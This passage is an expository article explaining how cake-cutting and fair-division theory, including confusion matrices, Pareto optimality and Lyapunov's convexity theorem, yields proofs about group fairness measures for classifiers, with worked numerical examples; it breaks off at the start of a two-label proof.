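# Cake-cutting and fair division as tools for proofs about algorithmic fairness

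## Cake division, classification and group fairness: the basic terms

Cake-cutting is the branch of mathematics that studies how to divide a resource among players who value its parts differently. The cake stands for any good that people can divide as finely as they like, such as land or broadcast time. Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies whether programs that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a university place, treat social groups alike.

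The word "fair" means different things in cake division and algorithmic fairness, but both fields study ways to divide something. A program that accepts some applicants and rejects the rest divides a population between two labels, much as a host divides a cake between two guests. Theorems about which divisions of a cake exist are therefore also theorems about which decisions such a program can make. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024; published in *Machine Learning* in 2025) uses this link to prove how several common fairness rules affect the best available program.

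The mathematics of fair division began during the Second World War with the Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach, according to the *Knaster* page of MacTutor, an online history of mathematics. *Cutting a Cake Is Not Always a "Piece of Cake"* (Kern, Neugebauer et al., 2021) traces the cake metaphor to work Steinhaus published in 1948.

### The cake and its players

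A cake-cutting problem starts with a set X, the cake, and a collection of subsets of X that count as pieces. Each player i has a value measure μᵢ, a function that assigns each piece a nonnegative value. Measures are additive, so the value of two non-overlapping pieces together is the sum of their values. A division splits the cake into one piece per player, S₁ to Sₙ, with nothing left over, and player i gets value μᵢ(Sᵢ). Textbooks usually scale the measures so that the whole cake is worth 1 to every player, but Favier and Calders allow any finite total.

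Not every subset of X can count as a piece. Kern and colleagues retell the classical reason, which Giuseppe Vitali found in 1905. Suppose the cake is the interval from 0 to 1 and a player values pieces by their length. Vitali broke the interval into a countably infinite family of sets that are all shifted copies of one another, so they must all have the same length. If that length is zero, the whole cake has length zero, and if it is positive, the cake is infinitely long. Both contradict the cake's length of 1. Mathematicians therefore admit only "measurable" pieces, a family that contains all intervals and everything one can build from them by taking complements and countable unions. The sets this excludes don't arise when cutting a real cake.

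A second technical condition, that the measure is atomless, matters more in practice. A measure is atomless if every piece of positive value contains a smaller piece whose value is also positive but strictly lower. An atom is a piece of positive value that cannot be reduced in this way, like an almond too hard to split. Cake-cutting theory normally assumes that there are no atoms. Populations of people may not satisfy this assumption, because a program cannot tell apart applicants whose recorded features are identical, so a large block of them behaves like an atom.

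### Four properties of a division

Nora and Tom are dividing a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. Nora values the chocolate at 0.8 and the vanilla at 0.2, while Tom values them at 0.4 and 0.6. Within each flavour, both care only about quantity.

- A division is proportional if each of the n players gets at least 1/n of the cake's value by their own measure: μᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ 1/n.
- It is envy-free if no player values somebody else's piece above their own: μᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ μᵢ(Sⱼ) for all i and j.
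- It is exact if every player values every piece at the same 1/n: μᵢ(Sⱼ) = 1/n for all i and j.
- It is Pareto-optimal if no other division gives one player more without giving another player less.

Suppose Nora takes the chocolate and Tom the vanilla. Nora values her share at 0.8 and Tom values his at 0.6, so the division is proportional, and neither would swap. It is also Pareto-optimal. To get a bit of vanilla worth 0.03 to Tom, Nora would have to give him chocolate worth 0.06 to her, but the vanilla is worth only 0.01 to her. No trade in the other direction is possible, since Tom has no chocolate to offer.

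Now suppose they halve both flavours. Everybody values both plates at 0.5, so the division is exact. Exactness implies envy-freeness, as Shah notes in lecture slides, but this division is wasteful because both players would do better with one flavour each. Giving Nora the entire cake is Pareto-optimal because any change would leave her with less, though few people would call it fair. Pareto-optimality is a standard of efficiency, and a division can have it with or without the other three properties.

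The oldest way to reach an envy-free division between two people is cut-and-choose. Nora cuts the cake into two parts that she values equally, and Tom picks the part he prefers. She might put five eighths of the chocolate on one plate and everything else on the other. Each plate is worth 0.5 to her, but Tom values them at 0.25 and 0.75, so he takes the second. If she instead halved both flavours, Tom would get 0.5. Both divisions are envy-free, but the first is better for Tom.

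For two players, proportionality and envy-freeness are equivalent, because if your piece is worth at least half the cake to you, the other is worth at most half. With three or more players, envy-freeness is the stronger condition. An envy-free division is always proportional, since each player values the n pieces at 1 in total and values no piece above their own, which must therefore be worth at least 1/n. In *Cake Cutting*, lecture notes from a Harvard course, Acharya and de Raaij (2026) show by example that the converse fails. Three players sit in a circle, and each values their own piece at 1/3, the next player's at 2/3 and the remaining piece at 0. The division is proportional, but each player envies the next.

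Much of the literature concerns procedures for finding such divisions and the number of queries they need. A query asks a player either for the value of an interval or for the point where a piece of a given value would end. Proportional division among n players takes roughly n log n queries. Envy-free division long seemed to need far more. Brams and Taylor found a procedure for any number of players in 1995, but nobody could bound its running time in advance. Aziz and Mackenzie supplied a bound in 2016, a tower of six n's, each the exponent of the one below. Aziz (2026), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, lowered the bound to a polynomial by proving that on the order of n⁶ log n queries always suffice. The best lower bound for deterministic procedures is of order n².

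Another part of the theory, the part that bears on classification, concerns the collection of all possible divisions rather than procedures. It covers which combinations of values the players can get at once and which of those are Pareto-optimal. It also applies when the players are not people. In an example from Favier and Calders, farmland is divided among crops, and the value of a plot to a crop is the yield it would have there.

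### Classifiers, scores and the confusion matrix

A classifier sorts the members of a population into classes. In the binary case, each individual has a true label y, which is 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). For a lender, 1 might mean that the applicant would repay. The lender does not know y, so it bases its decision ŷ (1 to accept, 0 to reject) on the applicant's features x, such as income and past defaults. A decision rule specifies how to choose ŷ for every x. The rule can be random, for example accepting people with certain features with probability 0.3.

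An individual's score is the probability P(y = 1 | x) that someone with features x has the positive label. If 70 per cent of all applicants with features x would repay, their score is 0.7. This score is a fact about the population. A bank's credit score or a trained model's output is only an estimate of it and may be badly off. The theorems of Favier and Calders assume true scores, which accounts for much of the gap between the theorems and practice.

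The confusion matrix records how a rule's decisions line up with the truth. It has four entries, one for each combination of true label and decision, and each entry is the share of the population that falls there. Two of the entries are correct decisions:

η = P(ŷ = 0, y = 0), the share of the population that the rule correctly rejects,

ρ = P(ŷ = 1, y = 1), the share that it correctly accepts.

Both η and ρ are shares of the whole population, so if 40 per cent of people have the negative label, η cannot exceed 0.4, however good the rule is. The base rate π is the share of the population with the positive label. False negatives (people with the positive label whom the rule rejects) make up π − ρ of the population, and false positives (people with the negative label whom it accepts) make up 1 − π − η. So when the base rate is known, η and ρ determine the whole confusion matrix.

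We can compute ρ, η, the false positives and the false negatives from the scores alone. If a fraction w of the population has score s and the rule accepts all of them, they add ws to ρ and w(1 − s) to the false positives. If the rule rejects them, they add w(1 − s) to η and ws to the false negatives.

### Measures of group fairness

Group fairness compares the confusion matrices of different groups, such as men and women. There are many ways to compare two matrices, and they can lead to different conclusions about fairness. The best-known dispute dates from 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica objected that the tool's false positive and false negative rates differed between Black and white defendants. Its makers replied that defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates in both groups.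 Equal error rates and equal rearrest rates at each score are both recognised standards of fairness.

Six standards matter most for what follows. Each holds when a particular quantity is the same in every group. That quantity is a function of η, ρ and π, which now refer to a single group.

- Demographic parity: the groups have the same acceptance rate, P(ŷ = 1) = ρ + 1 − π − η. True labels play no part in the comparison.
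- Equal opportunity: people with the positive label have the same chance of acceptance in every group. This chance is the true positive rate, P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1) = ρ/π.
- Equal false positive rates: people with the negative label have the same chance of acceptance in every group, P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0) = 1 − η/(1 − π).
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity and equal false positive rates hold together.
- Predictive parity: the people whom the rule accepts are equally likely to have the positive label in every group. This likelihood is the rule's precision, P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1) = ρ/(ρ + 1 − π − η).
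- Equal accuracy: the rule makes the same share of correct decisions in every group, P(ŷ = y) = η + ρ.

The names of these criteria vary between papers. Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, call equal false positive rates "predictive equality". Favier and Calders call the same condition "equal risk" and state it in terms of correct rejections. Defrance and De Bie credit demographic parity to Dwork and colleagues (2012), equal opportunity and equal false positive rates to Hardt and colleagues (2016), predictive parity to Chouldechova (2016) and equal accuracy to Berk and colleagues (2021).

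### Two groups

Two simple populations illustrate these measures. In group A, half the people have score 0.9 and half have score 0.3, so the base rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Favier and Calders also use this population as an example. In group B, half the people have score 0.7 and half have score 0.3, so the base rate is 0.5.

Consider the rule "accept only the high scorers", which accepts the better half of each group. In group A the accepted half contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to ρ and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the false positives. The rejected half contributes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to η and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the false negatives. The same arithmetic for group B completes the two matrices:

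| Share of the group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, positive label (ρ) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Accepted, negative label | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Rejected, positive label | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Rejected, negative label (η) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The fairness measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Quantity to compare | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
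| Equal opportunity | true positive rate | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Equal false positive rates | false positive rate | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| Predictive parity | precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Equal accuracy | accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Only demographic parity holds, because half the members of each group happen to be high scorers. A classifier that predicted every label correctly would violate demographic parity, since it would accept 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, but it would satisfy all the other criteria.

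Without an oracle, some of these measures cannot hold together. Precision depends on the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rate:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

If group B had the same error rates as group A, 0.75 and 0.125, its precision would be 0.375/0.4375, or about 0.86, against 0.90 in group A, solely because its base rate is lower. Nobody in either group has a score of 0 or 1, so any rule that accepts some people from both groups produces both true and false positives in each, and it cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. Chouldechova proved in 2016 that differing base rates create this conflict in general. With equal base rates the conflict disappears, because the two confusion matrices can then be identical. Defrance and De Bie later worked out which definitions can be combined when base rates differ. Starting from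 seven definitions (all of the above except equalized odds, which is itself a combination, plus two more), they found twelve maximal combinations, meaning that no other definition from the seven can be added, and each contains at most three.

A single measure, by contrast, is often easy to satisfy. Accepting everybody achieves both demographic parity and equalized odds, but η = 0 in both groups and the decisions give no information about any applicant. Satisfying a measure with a good rule is harder. Suppose the lender wants equal opportunity and decides to raise group B's true positive rate from 0.70 to 0.75. It can do this by accepting one in six of B's low scorers as well as all the high scorers, which raises ρ from 0.35 to 0.375. But η falls from 0.35 to about 0.29, accuracy in group B drops from 0.70 to about 0.67, and the false positive rate, already more than twice that of group A,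 rises from 0.30 to about 0.42.

Another rule may achieve equal opportunity with a smaller loss. We can't find out by testing rules one by one, because there are infinitely many, especially if rules may accept people at random. Instead, we need to know which pairs (η, ρ) rules can achieve in each group. We can then ask how a fairness requirement affects the best of those pairs, and whether it can make the best remaining rule cherry-pick by accepting a lower-scoring member of a group while rejecting a higher-scoring one.

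## How a division of a cake becomes a classifier, and back

A decision rule splits a population by the label each person receives. To treat this split as a division of a cake, we have to specify who the players are and what each piece is worth to them. Favier and Calders take the population as the cake and the labels as the players.

### From classifier to cake

Suppose there are n labels, and a rule gives every individual one of them with certainty. The piece that goes to label j is the set of people who receive label j:

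Sⱼ = {x : ŷ(x) = j}.

The value of any piece Q to label i is the share of the population that lies in Q and truly has label i:

μᵢ(Q) = P(x ∈ Q, y = i).

To compute this value, we take each kind of person in Q, multiply their share of the population by their probability of having label i, and add up the results. These values are additive, so μᵢ is a measure, as cake-cutting requires. Combining the two definitions gives

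μᵢ(Sⱼ) = P(ŷ = j, y = i).

The right-hand side is the confusion matrix entry for true label i and decision j, so a table of what every piece is worth to every player is a confusion matrix. In cake-cutting theory, the "individual pieces set" contains all combinations of values that the players can get from their own pieces. For a classifier, this is the achievable set of correct-decision rates, and with two labels it is the set of all achievable pairs (η, ρ).

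In group A from the earlier example, the high-scoring half is worth 0.45 to the positive label and 0.05 to the negative label, while the low-scoring half is worth 0.15 and 0.35. The rule "accept only the high scorers" gives each half to the label to which it is worth more, so the positive label gets ρ = 0.45 and the negative label gets η = 0.35.

The whole of group A is worth 0.6 to the positive label and 0.4 to the negative label, because its value to each label is the share of people in the group who have that label. If we rescale the measures so that the cake is worth 1 to each player, as textbooks do, the same division gives the positive label 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 and the negative label 0.35/0.4 = 0.875. These are the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

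So far the rule has been deterministic. A theorem in *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures* (Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) implies that random decisions add no new confusion matrices if the population has no atoms. For populations with atoms, Favier and Calders keep the correspondence by adding a dimension to the cake.

### From cake to classifier

The reverse translation starts with a cake and its players' measures, and has to produce a population in which each individual has a probability of carrying each label. The first step is to add up the measures and divide by their total:

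μ_X(Q) = (μ₁(Q) + … + μₙ(Q)) / (μ₁(X) + … + μₙ(X)).

This gives a probability measure on the cake. Under this measure, a piece counts as a large part of the population if the players together value it highly. The Radon–Nikodym theorem then supplies the probability of each label at each point.

The theorem generalizes the idea of density. If we know the density of a rock at every point, we can integrate it over any part of the rock to find that part's mass. The theorem tells us when we can go the other way and recover a density from the masses of the parts. Let ν and μ be two finite measures on the same pieces, and suppose that ν(Q) = 0 whenever μ(Q) = 0. Then there is a nonnegative function f such that

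ν(Q) = ∫_Q f dμ for every piece Q.

Any two functions with this property are equal except on a set of μ-measure zero. The condition is necessary because a density always integrates to zero over a region with no volume, so it could not give that region positive mass.

For a cake, the condition always holds, because if the players' combined value for a piece is zero, each of them must value it at zero. Player i's measure, divided by the same total as before, therefore has a density with respect to μ_X, and this density is P(y = i | x). The scaled measures add up to μ_X, so the n densities add up to 1 at almost every point, as probabilities must. P(y = i | x) is player i's share of the total value at x.

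Alice and George are dividing a cake with four parts: chocolate, lemon, vanilla and cherries. Each of them values the whole cake at 30.

| | Chocolate | Lemon | Vanilla | Cherries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice | 18 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Value to George | 18 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Share of the population | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Probability of "Alice" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

We can picture the new population as a bag of 60 tickets, one for each unit of value. Each ticket has a flavour on the front and the name of the person who holds that unit on the back. The 36 chocolate tickets make up 0.60 of the bag. Alice's name is on half of the chocolate tickets, all nine lemon tickets, one of the five vanilla tickets and two of the ten cherry tickets. The classification problem is to guess the name from the flavour.

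Each division of the cake is now a guessing rule. If Alice gets the lemon, the rule is to guess "Alice" whenever the ticket shows lemon. Her value for her own piece is the number of her tickets that the rule gets right, and the same is true for George. The rule's accuracy is the total value of the division divided by 60.

| Alice's piece | Alice's value | George's value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
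| Lemon and chocolate | 27 | 12 | 39/60 = 65% |
| Lemon and half the chocolate | 18 | 21 | 39/60 = 65% |
| Lemon | 9 | 30 | 39/60 = 65% |
| Vanilla and cherries | 3 | 18 | 21/60 = 35% |

No rule can be more than 65 per cent accurate. The best guess is "Alice" for lemon and "George" for vanilla and cherries, and for chocolate either guess is right half the time. The three best divisions differ only in who gets the chocolate, so they have the same accuracy but different confusion matrices. The first rule correctly labels 27 of Alice's 30 tickets but only 12 of George's, while the third correctly labels 9 of hers and all of his.

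The last division is wasteful because Alice and George could both gain by trading. If Alice gave George the cherries in return for two ninths of the chocolate, she would lose 2 and gain 4, and he would lose 4 and gain 8. Making the same change to the guessing rule raises the number of correct guesses from 21 to 27 out of 60.

This translation depends on the units we use to measure each player's values. If we double all of Alice's numbers, she values the cake at 60 and George still values it at 30. The share of tickets with her name on them rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as does the probability of "Alice" for chocolate. Guessing "Alice" for chocolate is now strictly better than guessing "George", and the best accuracy becomes 66/90, or about 73 per cent. The Pareto-optimal divisions stay the same, because a trade that benefits Alice still benefits her when we double her numbers. Choosing the players'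 units therefore means choosing the labels' base rates, which affects which efficient rule is most accurate but not which rules are efficient.

### One cake for all problems

For Alice and George's problem, vanilla and cherries differ only in quantity, because the probability of "Alice" is 0.2 for both. Any two parts of a cake with the same probabilities are interchangeable in this way, so we can discard almost everything we know about the people in a population.

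If a rule treats people with the same label probabilities differently, we can replace it with one that treats them all alike and has the same confusion matrix. The new rule gives each of them label j with a probability equal to the fraction of them who received it before. A person with features x who receives label j with probability dⱼ(x) contributes dⱼ(x) · P(y = i | x) to the matrix entry for true label i and decision j. Within this group, P(y = i | x) is constant, so only the average of dⱼ(x) matters, and the replacement leaves that average unchanged. Favier and Calders derive this result from a theorem about efficient divisions, but the averaging argument is enough to prove it.

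For example, suppose Alice gets the cherries and George the vanilla. Together the two flavours make up a quarter of all tickets. Two thirds of these are cherry tickets, and a fifth of the tickets in each flavour are Alice's. A rule that treats the two flavours alike and guesses "Alice" with probability 2/3 correctly guesses "Alice" for 0.25 × 2/3 × 0.2 = 1/30 of all tickets. This is the same share as under the original division, where 2 of the 60 tickets are cherry tickets that belong to Alice. The other entries match too.

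So only a person's n label probabilities matter. These are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the set of all such lists is a simplex. With two labels, the simplex is a line segment, and each person's position on it is their score, from 0 to 1. With three labels it is a triangle, and with four it is a tetrahedron. We can place each person at the point given by their probabilities and record how much of the population is at each point. Group A becomes two heaps of equal size, at 0.9 and 0.3. Alice and George's cake becomes three heaps: 0.25 of the population at 0.2, 0.60 at 0.5, and 0.15 at 1.

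Favier and Calders describe the simplex as a universal space for classification problems. The space and the probabilities at each point are the same for every problem, and only the distribution of the population over the space changes. If a bank's applicants and a hospital's patients have the same distribution of scores, the bank and the hospital can achieve the same confusion matrices. People with the same scores share a point in the simplex, so the distribution can have atoms even when the original population has none, which is why the universal cake also needs the extra dimension.

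For group fairness, we have to move each group to its own copy of the simplex. Exchanging a man and a woman with the same score doesn't change the confusion matrix of the whole population, but it may change the separate matrices for men and women. A problem with two groups therefore involves two cakes with the same two players.

Cake-cutting theorists knew this construction long before anyone applied it to fairness. They call the set of points the cake occupies in the simplex the Radon–Nikodym set. In *Geometric Object #2*, a chapter of the book *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*, Barbanel (2005) attributes much of the material to D. Weller. He contrasts this set, which represents the cake and can be used to construct divisions with particular properties, with the individual pieces set, which represents all possible divisions. In *Characterizing and Finding the Pareto Optimal Equitable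 Allocation of Homogeneous Divisible Goods*, Dall'Aglio, Di Luca and Milone (2016) draw the Radon–Nikodym set for three players as a triangle with a player at each corner. A good lies closer to a player's corner the larger that player's share of the total value the three players place on it.

### Efficient division, public projects and hypothesis tests

Favier and Calders credit Dvoretzky and colleagues with being the first to explore the link between dividing goods and making decisions. In the first version of their paper, Favier and Calders write that the link's ramifications "seem to have been partially forgotten".

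Another early account comes from economics. *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) showed that three problems have the same mathematical structure. The first is how to divide goods between two people so that one gets as much as possible while the other gets a guaranteed minimum; the paper's example is dividing forest land between hunters and campers. The second is how a government agency with a fixed budget should choose among public projects. The third is how to test a statistical hypothesis.

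In each case there is a list of items, and item i comes with two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ. We choose a fraction δᵢ between 0 and 1 of each item so as to

maximize Σ δᵢaᵢ subject to Σ δᵢbᵢ ≤ R.

The solution is to rank the items by the ratio aᵢ/bᵢ and take them from highest to lowest until we reach the limit R. The ratio at which we stop is the critical ratio λ. We take every item with a higher ratio in full, reject every item with a lower ratio, and may take a fraction of an item whose ratio is exactly λ.

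Weinstein and Zeckhauser illustrate this with five goods and two people, A and B.

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 20 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Value to B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Ratio | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.75 |

B values the five goods at 140 together and must get at least half of that, 70. The goods with the lowest ratios, 5 and 1, give B 60. B needs another 10, which is a third of good 2's value to B, so the critical ratio is good 2's ratio, 2.0. A gets goods 3 and 4, and a lottery gives good 2 to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3. A's expected value is 100 + 40 + 40 = 180, the most A can get while B gets at least 70.

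The same table describes a choice among five public projects if we read the first row as net benefits and the second as costs. An agency with a budget of 70 should carry out projects 3 and 4 and two thirds of project 2, for a total net benefit of 180.

The third problem involves an experiment with five possible outcomes and two hypotheses, A and B. After seeing the outcome, a statistician has to guess which hypothesis is true. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson asked how to minimize the probability of one kind of wrong guess while keeping the probability of the other within a fixed limit. We can turn the values in the table into the probabilities of the outcomes under each hypothesis by dividing A's values by their total of 250 and B's by their total of 140. Good 3, for instance, becomes an outcome with probability 0.40 under A and about 0.29 under B. The statistician guesses A after outcomes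 3 and 4, and with probability 2/3 after outcome 2. This test is wrong half the time if B is true and right with probability 180/250 = 0.72 if A is true. No other test with the same limit on wrong guesses under B is more likely to be right under A.

If the ratio between two players' values for a good is r, the good's score is r/(1 + r), so ranking goods by ratio is the same as ordering them by score along the segment from 0 to 1. The critical ratio of 2.0 corresponds to a cut-off score of 2/3.

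Weinstein and Zeckhauser also interpret the critical ratio λ as a weight and as a price. It is a weight because we get the same division if we drop B's guaranteed minimum and maximize A's value plus λ times B's value. It is a price because, if we raise B's minimum slightly, A loses λ units for each unit that B gains (two units in the example). Varying λ from zero to infinity gives all the efficient divisions. For a statistician who has prior probabilities for the two hypotheses and considers both errors equally bad, the right λ is the ratio of those probabilities. If one error is worse, we also multiply by the ratio of the losses.

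The method also works for more than two players. In a second example, A, B and C share six goods. The goal is to give A as much as possible while B and C each get at least a third of their own total of 150. The last row of the table gives each good's position in the triangle, calculated from the values above it.

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 20 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
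| Value to B | 20 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Value to C | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Share of A, B, C | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.32, 0.21 | 0.63, 0.13, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.47 | 0.80, 0.07, 0.13 |

Each pair of players now has a critical ratio: 1.5 between A and B, 1.5 between A and C, and 1.0 between B and C. Weinstein and Zeckhauser compare these to exchange rates between countries, which adjust until the market clears. A gets goods 3, 4 and 6, which lie nearest to A's corner, and a one-third chance of good 2. B gets the remaining two-thirds chance of good 2, and C gets good 5. B and C each get a one-half chance of good 1, which lies at the centre of the triangle. A's value is 220, and B's and C's are exactly 50 each.

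### What changes with three or more labels

Adding a third player causes difficulty in classification but not in dividing goods. In cake-cutting, players care only about their own piece, so it makes no difference to B how A and C split the rest. For a classifier, the corresponding difference can be important.

Favier and Calders imagine two algorithms that predict whether a person's blood pressure is low, even or high. The entries below are percentages of the population.

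| True label | First algorithm: low, even, high | Second algorithm: low, even, high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12, 15, 3 | 15, 5, 10 |
| Even | 15, 15, 0 | 15, 15, 0 |
| High | 0, 0, 40 | 0, 0, 40 |

The second algorithm recognizes more people with low blood pressure (15 per cent of the population against 12) and does equally well on the other two labels, so it is a Pareto improvement. Its accuracy is 70 per cent against 67. But it predicts high blood pressure for 10 per cent of the population whose blood pressure is actually low, up from 3 per cent. A doctor who relied on this prediction might give these patients drugs that lower their blood pressure further.

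Which algorithm is better depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose that mistaking low for high is c times as harmful as mistaking low for even. Then the total harm from errors on people with low blood pressure is 15 + 3c under the first algorithm and 5 + 10c under the second. The first algorithm is better when c is greater than 10/7, or about 1.4.

With two labels, a Pareto improvement cannot increase either kind of error, because each true label has only one possible error and every additional correct decision removes one. With three labels, each true label has two possible errors, and one can grow while their sum shrinks. An algorithm that makes no more errors of any kind than another is always at least as good in the Pareto sense, but the converse fails. The full confusion matrix records each kind of error separately, since it lists what every piece is worth to every player, but the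 Pareto comparison uses only the diagonal. Favier and Calders restrict their fairness theorems to two labels for this reason.

### The players are labels, not people

A second limit, which applies however many labels there are, is that the division is fair to the labels rather than to the people being classified. If Alice and George divide a cake, they are the players, and a fair division is fair to them. But when a lender divides its applicants between "accept" and "reject", the players are the two labels and the applicants are the cake. Nobody is harmed if a label gets a poor piece, and the applicants' wishes don't enter the calculation. An applicant with a score of 0.3 may want the loan just as much as one with a score of 0.9, but is worth only a third as much to the "accept" label.

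The textbook fairness properties have a meaning for classifiers, though not an ethical one. With two labels, proportionality and envy-freeness both mean that the rule correctly labels at least half of the people with each true label. In an exact division, which satisfies the strictest of these properties, the rule accepts half of the people with each true label. The lender could achieve this by tossing a coin for every applicant.

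A rule can be envy-free between the labels and still treat people badly. Suppose the lender accepts two thirds of the high scorers in group A and one third of the low scorers, choosing them at random. Each label's own piece is worth more to it than the other piece (0.35 against 0.25 for the positive label, and 0.25 against 0.15 for the negative label), so the division is envy-free. Yet the lender rejects a third of the applicants with a score of 0.9 while accepting a third of those with a score of 0.3, which is cherry-picking.

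These properties also don't compare social groups. The rule "accept only the high scorers" is envy-free in both group A and group B, although the two groups have different true positive rates, false positive rates, precision and accuracy. Measures that do compare groups are still narrower than the everyday idea of fairness. Favier and Calders note that researchers often call a model fair when it satisfies a chosen constraint, which doesn't make it fair in the broader ethical sense. Their proofs use the theory of efficient divisions and the shape of the achievable set from cake-cutting, neither of which depends on whether the players are people.

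## Why the set of achievable results is closed and convex

If a lender accepts a share a of group A's high scorers and a share b of its low scorers, its rates are

η = 0.4 − 0.05a − 0.35b and ρ = 0.45a + 0.15b.

Nothing else about the rule affects the result, because people with the same score are interchangeable. As a and b vary from 0 to 1, the point (a, b) covers a square, and the formulas map this square to a parallelogram. Its corners are the results of the four rules that accept all or none of each half of the group.

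| Rule | η | ρ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everybody | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Accept only the high scorers | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Accept everybody | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accept only the low scorers | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

This parallelogram is group A's achievable set. If we plot η horizontally and ρ vertically, one diagonal runs from (0.4, 0) to (0, 0.6). The corner for "accept only the high scorers" lies above this diagonal, towards the point (0.4, 0.6) that a perfect classifier would reach. The pair (0.3, 0.45) is inside the set, attained with a = 0.95 and b = 0.15. The pair (0.3, 0.5) would be as accurate as the best rule, but attaining it would require a to be about 1.07, so no rule does.

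The set is symmetric about its centre, (0.2, 0.3). If the lender reverses every decision, each correct decision becomes an error, and the pair (η, ρ) becomes (0.4 − η, 0.6 − ρ), the point directly opposite. Reversing the most accurate rule gives the least accurate one, and tossing a coin for every applicant gives the centre. Dai and Feinberg (2011), in *Extension of Lyapunov's Convexity Theorem to Subranges*, use the more general fact that the values several players give to all possible pieces of a cake are symmetric about half the value of the whole cake. With three or more labels, a decision has no single opposite, and the set of correct-decision rates is generally not symmetric in this way.

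The area of the set measures how well the features separate people. Two blocks with shares v and w of a group and scores s and t contribute vw|s − t| to the area, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15 for group A and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 for group B. The set would shrink to the diagonal if everyone had the same score, and it would fill a rectangle with sides 1 − π and π if every score were 0 or 1.

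Proofs about fairness rely on this set being convex and closed. It is convex because it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Closed means that if rules can come as close as we like to some pair of rates, some rule attains that pair exactly. For group A, both properties follow from the formulas. The general case needs a theorem, because a real population may contain infinitely many kinds of people and a lender may be unwilling to decide by lottery.

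### Lyapunov's theorem and its extensions

The Soviet mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, publishing as Liapounoff, proved the original theorem as a result in pure measure theory in *Sur les fonctions-vecteurs complètement additives* (1940). Suppose m players have finite, atomless measures μ₁ to μₘ on the same cake. Every piece S then has a list of m values, (μ₁(S), …, μₘ(S)). By Lyapunov's theorem, the set of all such lists is closed, bounded and convex.

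This is enough for two labels. Let S be the set of people whom the rule accepts. S has value ρ for the positive label and value 1 − π − η, the share of false positives, for the negative label. The achievable set is therefore Lyapunov's set with one axis reversed and shifted.

With three or more labels, we have to choose several pieces at once, and checking each one separately isn't enough. Dai and Feinberg construct a cake with six uniform regions, worth (30, 40, 10), (40, 10, 20), (10, 20, 20), (10, 20, 30), (15, 10, 20) and (5, 30, 25) to three players. The target is a division into pieces worth (56, 29, 31), (24, 41, 19) and (30, 60, 75). These values add up to the value of the whole cake, and some piece attains each of them, but no division attains all three. The first two add up to (80, 70, 50), a corner of Lyapunov's set, so the first two pieces together must be exactly the first three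 regions. Getting (56, 29, 31) from those regions would take 1.1 times the second one. In classification terms, each column of a three-label confusion matrix can be possible by itself even though no rule produces the whole matrix.

For each division into n pieces, Dvoretzky and colleagues listed the value of every piece to every player. They proved that the set of all such lists is closed, bounded and convex if the measures are atomless, and that randomized divisions add no new lists to this set.

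Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz wanted to improve the theory of statistical decisions and games. In *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* (1951), they explain that the general existence of minimax strategies (those with the best guaranteed result) depends on the set of strategies being convex. Theorists had obtained convexity by letting people randomize. They proved that, with finitely many atomless distributions and finitely many possible decisions, people could do equally well without randomizing.

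Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier brought the theorem to cake-cutting in 1961. They put the value of each piece to each player in a matrix, which for a classifier is the confusion matrix. They then used the fact that the set of these matrices is closed and convex to show that several kinds of division exist. One is the exact division, which Hugo Steinhaus had earlier asserted exists and Jerzy Neyman had noted in 1946. Another is a division with the greatest possible total value. They also showed that if the whole cake is worth 1 to every player and at least two players have different measures, some division gives each of the n players more than 1/n.

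### A proof for two labels

*The Range of a Vector-Valued Measure* (Uhl, 1969) lists several later proofs of Lyapunov's theorem, including a simplified one by Paul Halmos in 1948 and a "very elegant short proof" by Joram Lindenstrauss in 1966. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026), a study of how the boundaries of map zones affect statistics, gives Lindenstrauss's argument in full. For two labels, that argument can be combined with part of the 1951 proof as follows.

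We start by allowing randomized rules. Let d(x) be the probability that a rule accepts someone with features x, and let s(x) be that person's score. Then

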